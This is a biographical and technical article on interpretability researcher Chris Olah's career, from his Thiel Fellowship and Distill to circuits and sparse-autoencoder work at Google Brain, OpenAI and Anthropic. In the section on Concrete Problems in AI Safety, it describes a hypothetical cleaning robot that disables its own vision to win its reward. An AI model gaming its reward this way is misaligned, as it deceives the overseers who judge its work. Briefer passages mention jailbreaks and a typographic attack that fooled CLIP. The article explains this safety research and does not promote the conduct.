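# Chris Olah: Career and Work, from the Thiel Fellowship to Anthropic

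## How did Chris Olah become known in machine learning without a degree?

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He left university after about a year and never earned a degree. Before Anthropic, he worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and then at OpenAI. On his website, Olah describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks "into human understandable algorithms". He is now known mostly for this work, but many people in the field first knew him for explaining other people's ideas unusually well.

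A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Each unit, called a neuron, takes in numbers and combines them into one output number, its activation. A learned number called a weight sets how strongly one neuron affects another. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, checks how wrong the answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds the network may be very good at its task, but its makers have only a huge list of weights.

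Interpretability is research into what happens inside such a network and why it gives the outputs it does. Olah (2018) used dog breeds to explain the need for it in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*. He said that networks recognise images far more accurately than any program people write directly, yet nobody really knows how they tell a retriever from a beagle. In a 2021 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that people would rush to study a creature from another planet if it had the same abilities.

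### From a court case to Google

Olah gives the fullest account of his early career in a second interview from the same year, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. The interviewer was 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. As a high-school student, Olah had joined HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto. When the G20 summit came to the city in 2010, another member was doing security research that included recording where temporary cameras were installed. The police raided the member's house, found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab, and decided that he was making bombs.

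Olah was in his first year at the University of Toronto and knew the man only a bit. He went to the bail hearings and took notes, then took a year off to attend the trial full time. The court acquitted the man of all charges. Olah doubts that he helped much. The most useful thing he did, he thinks, was to transcribe a video of an interrogation so that the defence lawyers could click on a line and jump to that moment. (The interview's host dates his leaving to 2009, which can't be right if the story begins with the summit.)

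During long lulls in the case, Olah worked on 3D printing. He designed printers and started a company with a friend to write open-source software for designing printable objects. In 2012 this work won him a Thiel Fellowship, which paid people under 20 to work on ambitious projects. He received $100,000 over two years. He told 80,000 Hours that the money mattered less than the endorsement. The adults around him had pushed him hard to stay away from the court case, and they "totally came around" once a third party had backed him. He could also tell them, and himself, that he could still go to university in two years.

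The printing project achieved little. Olah hoped a printer able to print its own parts would spread everywhere and perhaps end scarcity. He pitched this over dinner to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They had met through Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Karnofsky didn't think the work was valuable, but called it a great way to develop skills. Olah was miffed for years and now thinks Karnofsky was right. The parts a printer can't print are the hard ones, so printing 80% of a printer gives only the illusion of progress.

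About a year into the fellowship he switched to machine learning. His main collaborator on the printers had dropped out, and Michael Nielsen, whom Olah knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and running a seminar series to practise for it. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had achieved outstanding results in image recognition, and the field was about to grow rapidly. Nielsen treated Olah more or less as one of his graduate students for six months or a year.

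Olah then began writing to laboratories. When Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher in Montreal, put out a call for PhD students, Olah spent about a week writing an email asking to be considered. Bengio accepted him even though he had no undergraduate degree, but Olah didn't go. He also visited research groups to give talks on his modest early results. After a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, the senior engineer who led Google Brain, offered him an internship. The internship "went on and on and on", in Olah's words, for two years, until he became a full-time researcher.

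Accounts disagree on whether he came to Google in 2014 or 2015, but 2014 fits better with reports of how long he stayed. MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar*, a speaker biography from shortly before he moved to OpenAI in October 2018, lists five years at Google Brain. Olah estimates "five-ish", and the podcast's host says four. He would have been there less than four years if he had started in 2015, whereas a 2014 start requires only a little rounding up.

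Olah had something like a graduate education, with a stipend, a supervisor and a long apprenticeship. He didn't receive a degree, but his blog provided much of the evidence of ability that a degree would have.

### Two posts that made his name

Olah credits the blog's success to a combination of skills. He told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was very plausibly the best in the world at combining the two. Few people were trying to do both. A theme of the early posts was how hard machine learning is to understand. *Visualizing MNIST* (2014) opens with the claim that "no one understands machine learning" and attributes this to human brains, which reason well in two or three dimensions but badly in the thousands that networks use.

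*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) avoids this problem by studying networks small enough to draw. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. If a layer has two neurons, their activations can be used as coordinates, so each input becomes a point on a plane and each layer moves the points around. The last step always draws a straight line and assigns one class to each side. The earlier layers can only rearrange the points until a straight line can separate the classes.

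Take a disc of red points, all less than 1/3 from the centre, inside a ring of blue points between 2/3 and 1 from the centre. The post proves that no network with only two neurons per layer can separate them, however many layers it has. Each layer computes tanh(*Wx* + *b*). Here *x* is the point, *W* is the table of weights, *b* is a shift, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. There are two cases:

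- If *W* is invertible, every step can be undone. The layer stretches and squashes the plane but never tears it, folds it or puts two points in one place (mathematicians call such a map a homeomorphism). The ring therefore still encloses the disc after any number of layers. A straight line can't then divide them, because if the whole ring lay on one side of the line, everything inside the ring would lie there too.
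- If *W* is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a single point. Follow the direction of flattening out from any red point, and you hit the blue ring on both sides. Red and blue points land in the same place, and no later layer can tell them apart.

With a third neuron the problem becomes trivial. The layer now has three coordinates, so it can bend the flat sheet of points into a third dimension, where a plane can separate the colours. One solution can be built by hand from three neurons that point outwards from the centre, 120 degrees apart. Each acts as a switch that turns on when a point lies more than 1/3 of the way out in its direction. No red point gets that far in any direction, so all three switches stay off. Every blue point is more than 2/3 from the centre and within 60 degrees of one of the three directions, so it reaches more than 2/3 × cos 60° = 1/3 along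 that direction and turns on at least one switch. The three activations therefore add up to 0 for red points and 1 or more for blue points.

The result is neat but has limited practical reach. The two-neuron network in the post still classified about 80% of points correctly, and Olah writes that wider networks make such tasks quite easy. The proof also leaves out ReLU, a common alternative to tanh that can merge points because it turns every negative number into zero. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) later proved a limit on networks no wider than their input that also covers ReLU and again holds at any depth.

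Olah moved on from topology, the branch of mathematics behind the proof. In May 2025 he joined an online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an article based on his old post, and wrote that after a decade of trying he "just [hadn't] gotten that much traction out of it". Olah's original post holds up better as an example of how to investigate a failing network, because it gives an exact reason for the failure where most practitioners would have changed a setting and tried again.

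Olah's most-read piece, *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), explains the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. It contains no new results. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes information from each step to the next. In practice, ordinary recurrent networks fail to learn connections across long gaps. For example, to finish "I speak fluent…", a model may need the word "France" from much earlier in the text. LSTMs solve this problem, but their equations look hard to understand.

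Olah's way in was to start with one part, the cell state, which he compared to a conveyor belt running through every step. Gates control what goes on and comes off. A gate outputs numbers between 0 (let nothing through) and 1 (let everything through), and the network multiplies the information by them. The update at step *t* is then

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *C̃*ₜ

where *C*ₜ₋₁ is the old cell state, *f*ₜ the forget gate, *C̃*ₜ the new candidate information and *i*ₜ the input gate. A third gate decides how much of the result the network outputs. In his example the cell state holds the gender of a sentence's subject, so that the model can choose the right pronoun. When a new subject appears, the forget gate drops the old gender and the input gate lets in the new one. The equation also shows why the memory lasts: with *f*ₜ at 1 and *i*ₜ at 0, the old state passes through unchanged, for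 as many steps as needed.

Before publishing the post, Olah practised the explanation in two seminar series he taught. By his count, people had read the post several million times by 2021, and copies appear in course materials at Stanford and Northeastern University. He told 80,000 Hours that he sometimes feels a little sad that it is his most-read work. He also concluded that an author can justify an enormous amount of polishing on anything that becomes the standard explanation, because saving one second for each of a million readers saves nearly 280 hours.

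### Research debt and Distill

Olah and Shan Carter named the wider problem in their essay "Research Debt". The term is based on "technical debt" in software, the messy code that hurried programmers leave for whoever has to build on it. Researchers leave a similar debt when they publish half-digested ideas with poor notation and explanations. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah compared reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes higher. He thinks the climb, which many people are proud of, is often hard just because people have put so little effort into explaining.

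He backed this with simple arithmetic. In a field of *n* people, the work of explaining results grows in proportion to *n*, since each person explains their own, while the work of understanding them grows in proportion to *n*², since each person has to follow everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that each researcher has 1,000 hours, spends 100 writing up their work, and needs 10 to understand each colleague's. The field can reach 91 people before they can no longer all follow one another's work. If everyone spends 200 hours on writing and this halves the reading time, the limit rises to 161. The model is crude, since real researchers don't try to follow everyone, but it shows why extra effort by writers could keep a growing field from splitting.

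Olah co-founded the web journal Distill in 2017. Good tutorials and visualisations usually appeared as blog posts, which did little for anyone's chances of promotion. The idea was that a peer-reviewed journal could turn this unusual but valuable work into something a hiring committee would recognise. Distill's articles could include interactive diagrams that let readers explore an idea or a set of data for themselves, and the journal was accompanied by a prize for clear explanation.

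Distill went on hiatus in 2021, and in an interview that year Olah said he no longer believed two parts of the theory. The first was that lack of reward was the main obstacle. He said a Distill-style article might take five times the effort of an ordinary paper, so even full academic credit wouldn't make it worthwhile for someone focused on their career, and people wrote them out of passion. He also thought he had overestimated how many institutions a journal could sway. Flexible institutions judged good work on its merits wherever it appeared, traditional ones found Distill too weird to count, and few were in between.

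Running Distill was also demanding, and more political than Olah had expected. Some people thought it was corrupt for the editors to publish in their own journal. Olah answered that very few people made interactive articles, and most of them either helped run Distill or knew someone who did. This explained the overlap, but the conflict of interest remained. He still valued Distill as a demonstration of what a scientific article could be, and as a place to try new formats. For one controversial paper, the journal published responses by other researchers instead of using ordinary peer review, and some of the researchers spent months writing them.

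### His advice on university

Whether to go to university may be the question that strangers email Olah most often, and he wrote an essay about it in 2020. He told 80,000 Hours that almost everyone who writes to him should go. He thinks many people lack the self-discipline to keep working on hard things alone when nobody is making them. His test is whether someone has already finished a large project of their own, purely from self-motivation, and can afford to support themselves. Many of the Thiel fellows he saw thrive had done such projects, and some had completed a degree before they turned 20.

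Olah's own story gives further reasons for caution about skipping a degree. The field was small and growing fast when he entered it, and Google Brain had only about 30 people, which he says made it easier to get in. He also lost more than he realised at the time by missing university, which makes it much easier for young people to find friends and partners. At Google, even the other interns were PhD students quite a bit older than he was, and when he later tried to befriend students, some addressed him as "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern. He calls immigration an underrated concern, because almost every US visa requires an undergraduate degree. During the fellowship he had no visa and had to stay in Canada. He eventually entered the US on a visa for an "alien of extraordinary ability", which he describes as the main option for someone without a degree.

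## What did he find inside image models at Google Brain and OpenAI?

Olah worked mainly on image models from his internship at Google until he left OpenAI in December 2020. He began by making pictures of what a network responds to, and by the end he and his colleagues could read short algorithms directly off its weights. After giving up on topology, he tried compressing a layer's activations into a few dimensions, but he told 80,000 Hours that this didn't work very well for him either. He settled on an "almost stupidly simple" plan of finding out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect.

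Most of this work used one network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which won an image classification contest in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### DeepDream and feature visualization

Olah was still an intern when he and two Google software engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, published the first result in June 2015. In *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), they ran image classifiers in reverse, starting with random noise and changing it little by little until the network classified it as, say, a banana. This didn't work well until they also required neighbouring pixels to resemble each other, as they do in photographs. The method could expose mistakes in training. For example, pictures of dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached, perhaps because every dumbbell in the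 training photos had someone holding it.

They also started from ordinary photographs, chose a layer, and repeatedly amplified whatever that layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each change made it more birdlike and strengthened the bird-related activations, until a detailed bird appeared. These pictures became famous as DeepDream. Olah told 80,000 Hours that several serious neuroscientists emailed to ask whether the technique could explain what people see on drugs.

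Amplifying a whole layer doesn't show what any one neuron does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, refined a method for single neurons whose core idea other researchers had introduced in 2009. In outline, it works like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise, feed it to the network, and record the activation of the chosen neuron.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise that activation.
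3. Change all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, then repeat. The article's images took 2,560 steps.

In its simplest form each step is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *η* ∇*a*(*x*ₖ)

where *x*ₖ is the image after *k* steps, *a* is the neuron's activation, ∇*a* lists how fast the activation rises with each pixel, and *η* sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but there the weights change and the images stay fixed.

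Left unconstrained, the method produces images full of fine noise that greatly raises the activation but never occurs in real photographs. Olah and his coauthors shifted, resized and rotated the image by small random amounts before each step. This weakens noise that works only in one exact position, but not features such as an eye or a curve. They also represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and adjusted those instead of separate pixels, which reduced the fine noise. Mordvintsev had earlier found that a similar technique made a large difference, and Olah worked out that it was equivalent to doing the same search in different coordinates.

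Stronger constraints make the pictures prettier but harder to interpret. If a second network keeps the images photorealistic, it becomes unclear which details come from that network and which come from the one under study.

The photographs that activate a neuron most mix the cause of the activation with whatever tends to appear beside it, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. Both kinds of evidence are useful, because one optimised image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, the first optimised image suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah and his co-authors then generated several images that were made to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better explanation. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog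 fur.

### From single neurons to a map of a layer

Knowing that a neuron detects floppy ears doesn't tell you whether it mattered when the network labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Their estimate was

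contribution = *a* × ∂*s*/∂*a*

where *a* is the neuron's activation and *s* is the network's score for a category. With invented numbers, if the floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3 and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the Labrador score, it contributes 1.5. A reader of the interactive article could see a picture for each detector, where in the photograph it responded, and which categories it supported.

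The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate, which often isn't true when several layers lie in between. Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable, and they trusted theirs most between neighbouring layers. They hoped that people could one day give a model feedback on how it reached a decision, as well as on the decision itself, but noted that this might train the model to look good in the interface. Mordvintsev built the first prototypes in 2015, Olah generalised them and added attribution, and Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces.

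Each of those displays explained a single photograph. Shan Carter led the next step, a map of what a whole layer can represent. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used an algorithm to place similar sets of activations near each other on a flat map. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each square, and drew a feature visualization of the average. Animal heads appeared in one region and text in another.

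The atlas also led to a testable prediction. One detector that supported "great white shark" seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When the team pasted a small baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark. A larger baseball changed it to baseball. Ten such patches, tested on 1,000 photographs per category, produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. Patches that other researchers had optimised by computer worked far more reliably, but people had designed these from their understanding of the network, so the patches' success is good evidence that the understanding was at least partly right. The atlas has serious limits, because it can show only what occurs in the sampled photographs, and atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

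### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Olah's best-known work on safety from his Google years isn't about interpretability. He and Dario Amodei, who by then also worked at Google Brain, were equal lead contributors to a paper with colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss accidents from AI without relying on speculation about superintelligence. They described five problems that researchers could already experiment on, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

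- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route.
- Reward hacking: the designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should try out mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
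- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designers have given the robot the wrong goal. In the third, they can judge its behaviour correctly, but it isn't practical to do so often enough. The last two arise while the robot is learning or when its surroundings change.

The obvious fixes tend to fail. If the designers penalise any difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot would also resist changes that other people make. They could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying a heavy box. The paper described the problems clearly but offered few solutions.

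Olah and Amodei had known each other since Olah's 3D-printing days, and the paper made them collaborators. Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016, and Olah followed two years later. In the meantime, Olah's interpretability work was drawing closer to safety, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thanks Amodei and others for conversations about how the two relate. Olah later told 80,000 Hours that testing covers only the situations somebody thought to test. He looked inside models in large part to catch problems nobody had anticipated.

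### Reading algorithms from weights

At OpenAI, Olah led the interpretability team, Clarity, whose members included Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Ludwig Schubert. Researchers now call the team's approach mechanistic interpretability, a term generally credited to Olah. It aims to work out how a network computes its output, whereas a heat map of important pixels shows only which parts of the image mattered.

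Olah compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. Once you know what the neurons represent, you can start to read the weights. He first tried this in 2018, Goh extended his attempts, and Cammarata then worked out much larger circuits. The team published the results in Distill as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with commentary from other researchers.

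Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which is often just a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
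- Similar features and circuits form in different networks that do different tasks (universality).

They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims still look familiar today, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong.

Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some thought that image networks respond mainly to texture, and that apparent detectors for objects were a misreading. The team therefore chose a test case of intermediate difficulty, a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at its own angle. They offered seven kinds of evidence:

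- Images optimised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
- The neurons respond as expected to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a photograph rotates, one neuron's activation fades and the next one's rises. Together they cover the full circle.
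- The weights leading into the neurons form a readable method for finding curves.
- The later neurons that use them detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- The team set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

The last of these is especially hard to dismiss, because an explanation that missed something important would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work. The evidence strongly suggests that these neurons detect curves, though it can't rule out that something else occasionally activates them. The claim that most features are understandable has much weaker support. It rests on the team's impression after thousands of hours of studying neurons, and the essay gives no measured proportion.

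A car detector in the middle of InceptionV1 shows what a circuit looks like. It takes input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each position, so the effect of a wheel depends on where it is. Windows raise the car neuron's activation when they are at the top of the area it covers and lower it at the bottom. Wheels do the opposite. Car bodies raise it, especially at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with two positions and invented weights:

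| Input detector | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

The neuron adds up the weights for whatever is present and outputs zero if the total is negative. An upright car has its windows at the top and its body and wheels at the bottom, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If the photograph is upside down, the total is −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the output is 0. The weights amount to a rule that a car has windows above and wheels below.

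InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads using separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Each pathway suppresses the other over several layers, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. The network could have managed by detecting a crude jumble of fur, eyes and snout, and Olah and colleagues hadn't expected training to produce anything so orderly.

Several good examples therefore supported the second claim. It is also easy to test in principle, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. But in 2021 Olah said the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (essentially weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic, partly because many circuits are rotated copies of one another. This symmetry made the curve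 circuits about 50 times simpler to understand.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several types of network, including some trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. Olah told 80,000 Hours that features differ more in the later layers. A network trained to recognise places has neurons that detect the angle from which a building is seen, and lacks the many dog and cat detectors of an ImageNet network. Universality was a reasonable guess for simple visual features but mostly conjecture for other features.

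### Neurons with several meanings

The first claim also had an exception, which the team had known about since 2017. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the neuron isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning "having several meanings".

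Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine them one at a time. In the car circuit, the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The team suspected that polysemantic neurons arise because this spreading lets a network store more features than it has neurons, an idea they named superposition. They hoped to separate the meanings again, or to train networks that didn't mix them, but had no working method for either.

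### Neurons that respond to words

The team's last major discovery from Olah's time at OpenAI appeared in March 2021, after he had left. It concerned CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Goh as research lead. Olah helped frame the article and mentored the others.

CLIP's later layers contain neurons that respond to one subject in very different forms. Petrov and Goh found the first example, which responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares it to a neuron that neuroscientists had found in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Olah was tempted to say that such neurons represent concepts, but was nervous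 about putting it that way.

The same mixing of words and images makes CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Olah thought some people overestimated the danger and there might be an easy fix. Others soon found that better wording of the captions CLIP chose between made such errors much rarer. Olah valued the result because a finding about neurons had led to a concrete prediction about behaviour, as with the baseball and the whale.

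CLIP also contained many things nobody had looked for. Olah estimated that about 5% of its last layer was about geography, which he said he wouldn't have guessed in a hundred years. Some discoveries were troubling. One neuron linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These findings are a good reason to study networks without deciding in advance what should be there, although Olah did not yet know of a case where such a discovery had led to a better model.

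The neurons OpenAI found didn't account for everything CLIP could recognise. CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was in a combination of neurons, or in some more complicated form, and they didn't yet know how to find it.

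## What has his team at Anthropic learned about language models?

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021: Olah, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* traces the company's thinking to the mid-2010s, when some of the founders noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter and that the computing power behind the largest was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of them turned this pattern into scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows.

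Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group all believed more computing power would keep making models better, and that models would also need separate work on safety. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or selling AI products. He said they had a different vision of how to do these things, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive.

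With the move, Olah switched from studying image models to studying language models. Developers can discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, only by trial and error. Amodei has since argued that if they could look inside a model and see what it knows and how it works, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

### Induction heads

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. MLP layers contain neurons much like those in an image model. Attention layers contain "heads", which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

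*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) began with tiny models that had only attention layers. Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson were its core researchers, and Olah was the last author and the contact for correspondence. In models with two layers they found a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a text contains the name "Olah", split into the tokens "Ol" and "ah", and "Ol" then appears again:

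1. A head in the first layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "ah" carries the information "comes after Ol".
2. At the second "Ol", a head in the next layer looks for a token that carries this label and finds "ah".
3. That head raises the probability that "ah" comes next.

The team called the second head an induction head. It works even on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), led by Olsson, examined 34 models and found that these heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models become much better at using the earlier parts of a text. Removing the heads from small models damaged this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

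MLP layers were harder to understand. In 2022 the team tried changing the mathematical function inside each neuron, and *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that this made many more neurons understandable with little or no loss of performance. But the change also seemed to hide other features. The obvious possible explanation was superposition, the overlap of features that Olah's team at OpenAI had proposed to explain polysemantic neurons.

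### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show whether this can happen. Their contributions statement credits Olah with suggesting the toy model and Elhage with running it. The network has to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

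*x* holds the strengths of, say, five features, *h* is a compressed version of *x* with only two numbers, and *x′* is the network's reconstruction of *x*. *W* is a table of weights that gives each feature a direction in the plane, *W*ᵀ is that table with rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a shift. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, giving more weight to more important features.

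The outcome depends on how often the features are present. When they were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon has a cost. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of its strength to the reading for each neighbour. Features two corners away are 144° apart and contribute about −0.81. The table gives the readings for directions of length 1, with *b* left at zero:

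| Features present, each at strength 1 | Reading for feature 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature occurs alone, its reading is clear, with faint false readings for its neighbours. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. When all five occur together, they cancel out completely.

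Superposition works better than storing two features and ignoring the other three when features are rare. If exactly one feature is present, and each is equally likely, the pentagon's squared error is about 0.19. Storing only two features gives an average error of 0.6, because the network misses the feature three times out of five. If all five are present, the pentagon's error is 5 and the simpler scheme's is 3. Real networks also have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

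Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in a trained network, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later extended the toy model to 1,000 features. Its experiments suggest that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, can change how much superposition a network uses, so the amount may depend partly on ordinary training choices.

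### Pulling features apart

If features overlap, studying one neuron at a time is the wrong approach. The team's next tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes in a model's activations *h* and rebuilds them from a much longer list of features *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*h′* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and *h′*, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers in *f*. Because of the penalty, the autoencoder tends to represent each activation with few features.

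In the pentagon, for example, a point at corner 1 could come from feature 1 at strength 1. It could also come from the two neighbouring features together, each at a strength of about 1.62, for a total of 3.24. The penalty favours the simpler explanation, which is right if features are rare.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) tested this on a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and others led the work, again with Olah as last author. The paper focuses on an autoencoder with 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A human rater scored how well they could explain each feature or neuron. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12. Larger autoencoders split some features into finer ones, so no list of features was obviously complete.

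*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), led by Templeton and Tom Conerly, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest of three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated in a test on 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. People often quote 34 million as the number of features found.

One of the working features activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. To test whether the model used the feature, they fixed it at ten times its highest normal value. When they then asked Claude about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. This is much better evidence than a list of matching texts, because changing the feature changed what the model did in a way you would expect from its label.

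The team acknowledged that it had not found many of Claude's features. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Finding every feature this way would take far more computing power than training Claude had taken. Some features concerned deception and other dangerous subjects. Finding a deception feature doesn't show that the model deceives anyone, because a model needs to represent deception just to understand a story about a liar.

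Outside researchers raised further problems. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction at just one layer usually makes the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warned that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish.) A readable label by itself is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The Golden Gate test gives stronger evidence, but the team could run such tests on only a small share of the features.

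### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A circuit consists of features and the connections between them. In 2025 the team published a method for tracing how features affect one another, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Jack Lindsey was the paper's lead author, and Olah was a co-author but not a core contributor.

The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed the minor connections, grouped similar features by hand, and drew the rest as a diagram.

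In their best-known example, the researchers ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features that prompt the model to name a capital, producing "Austin". A more direct connection also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

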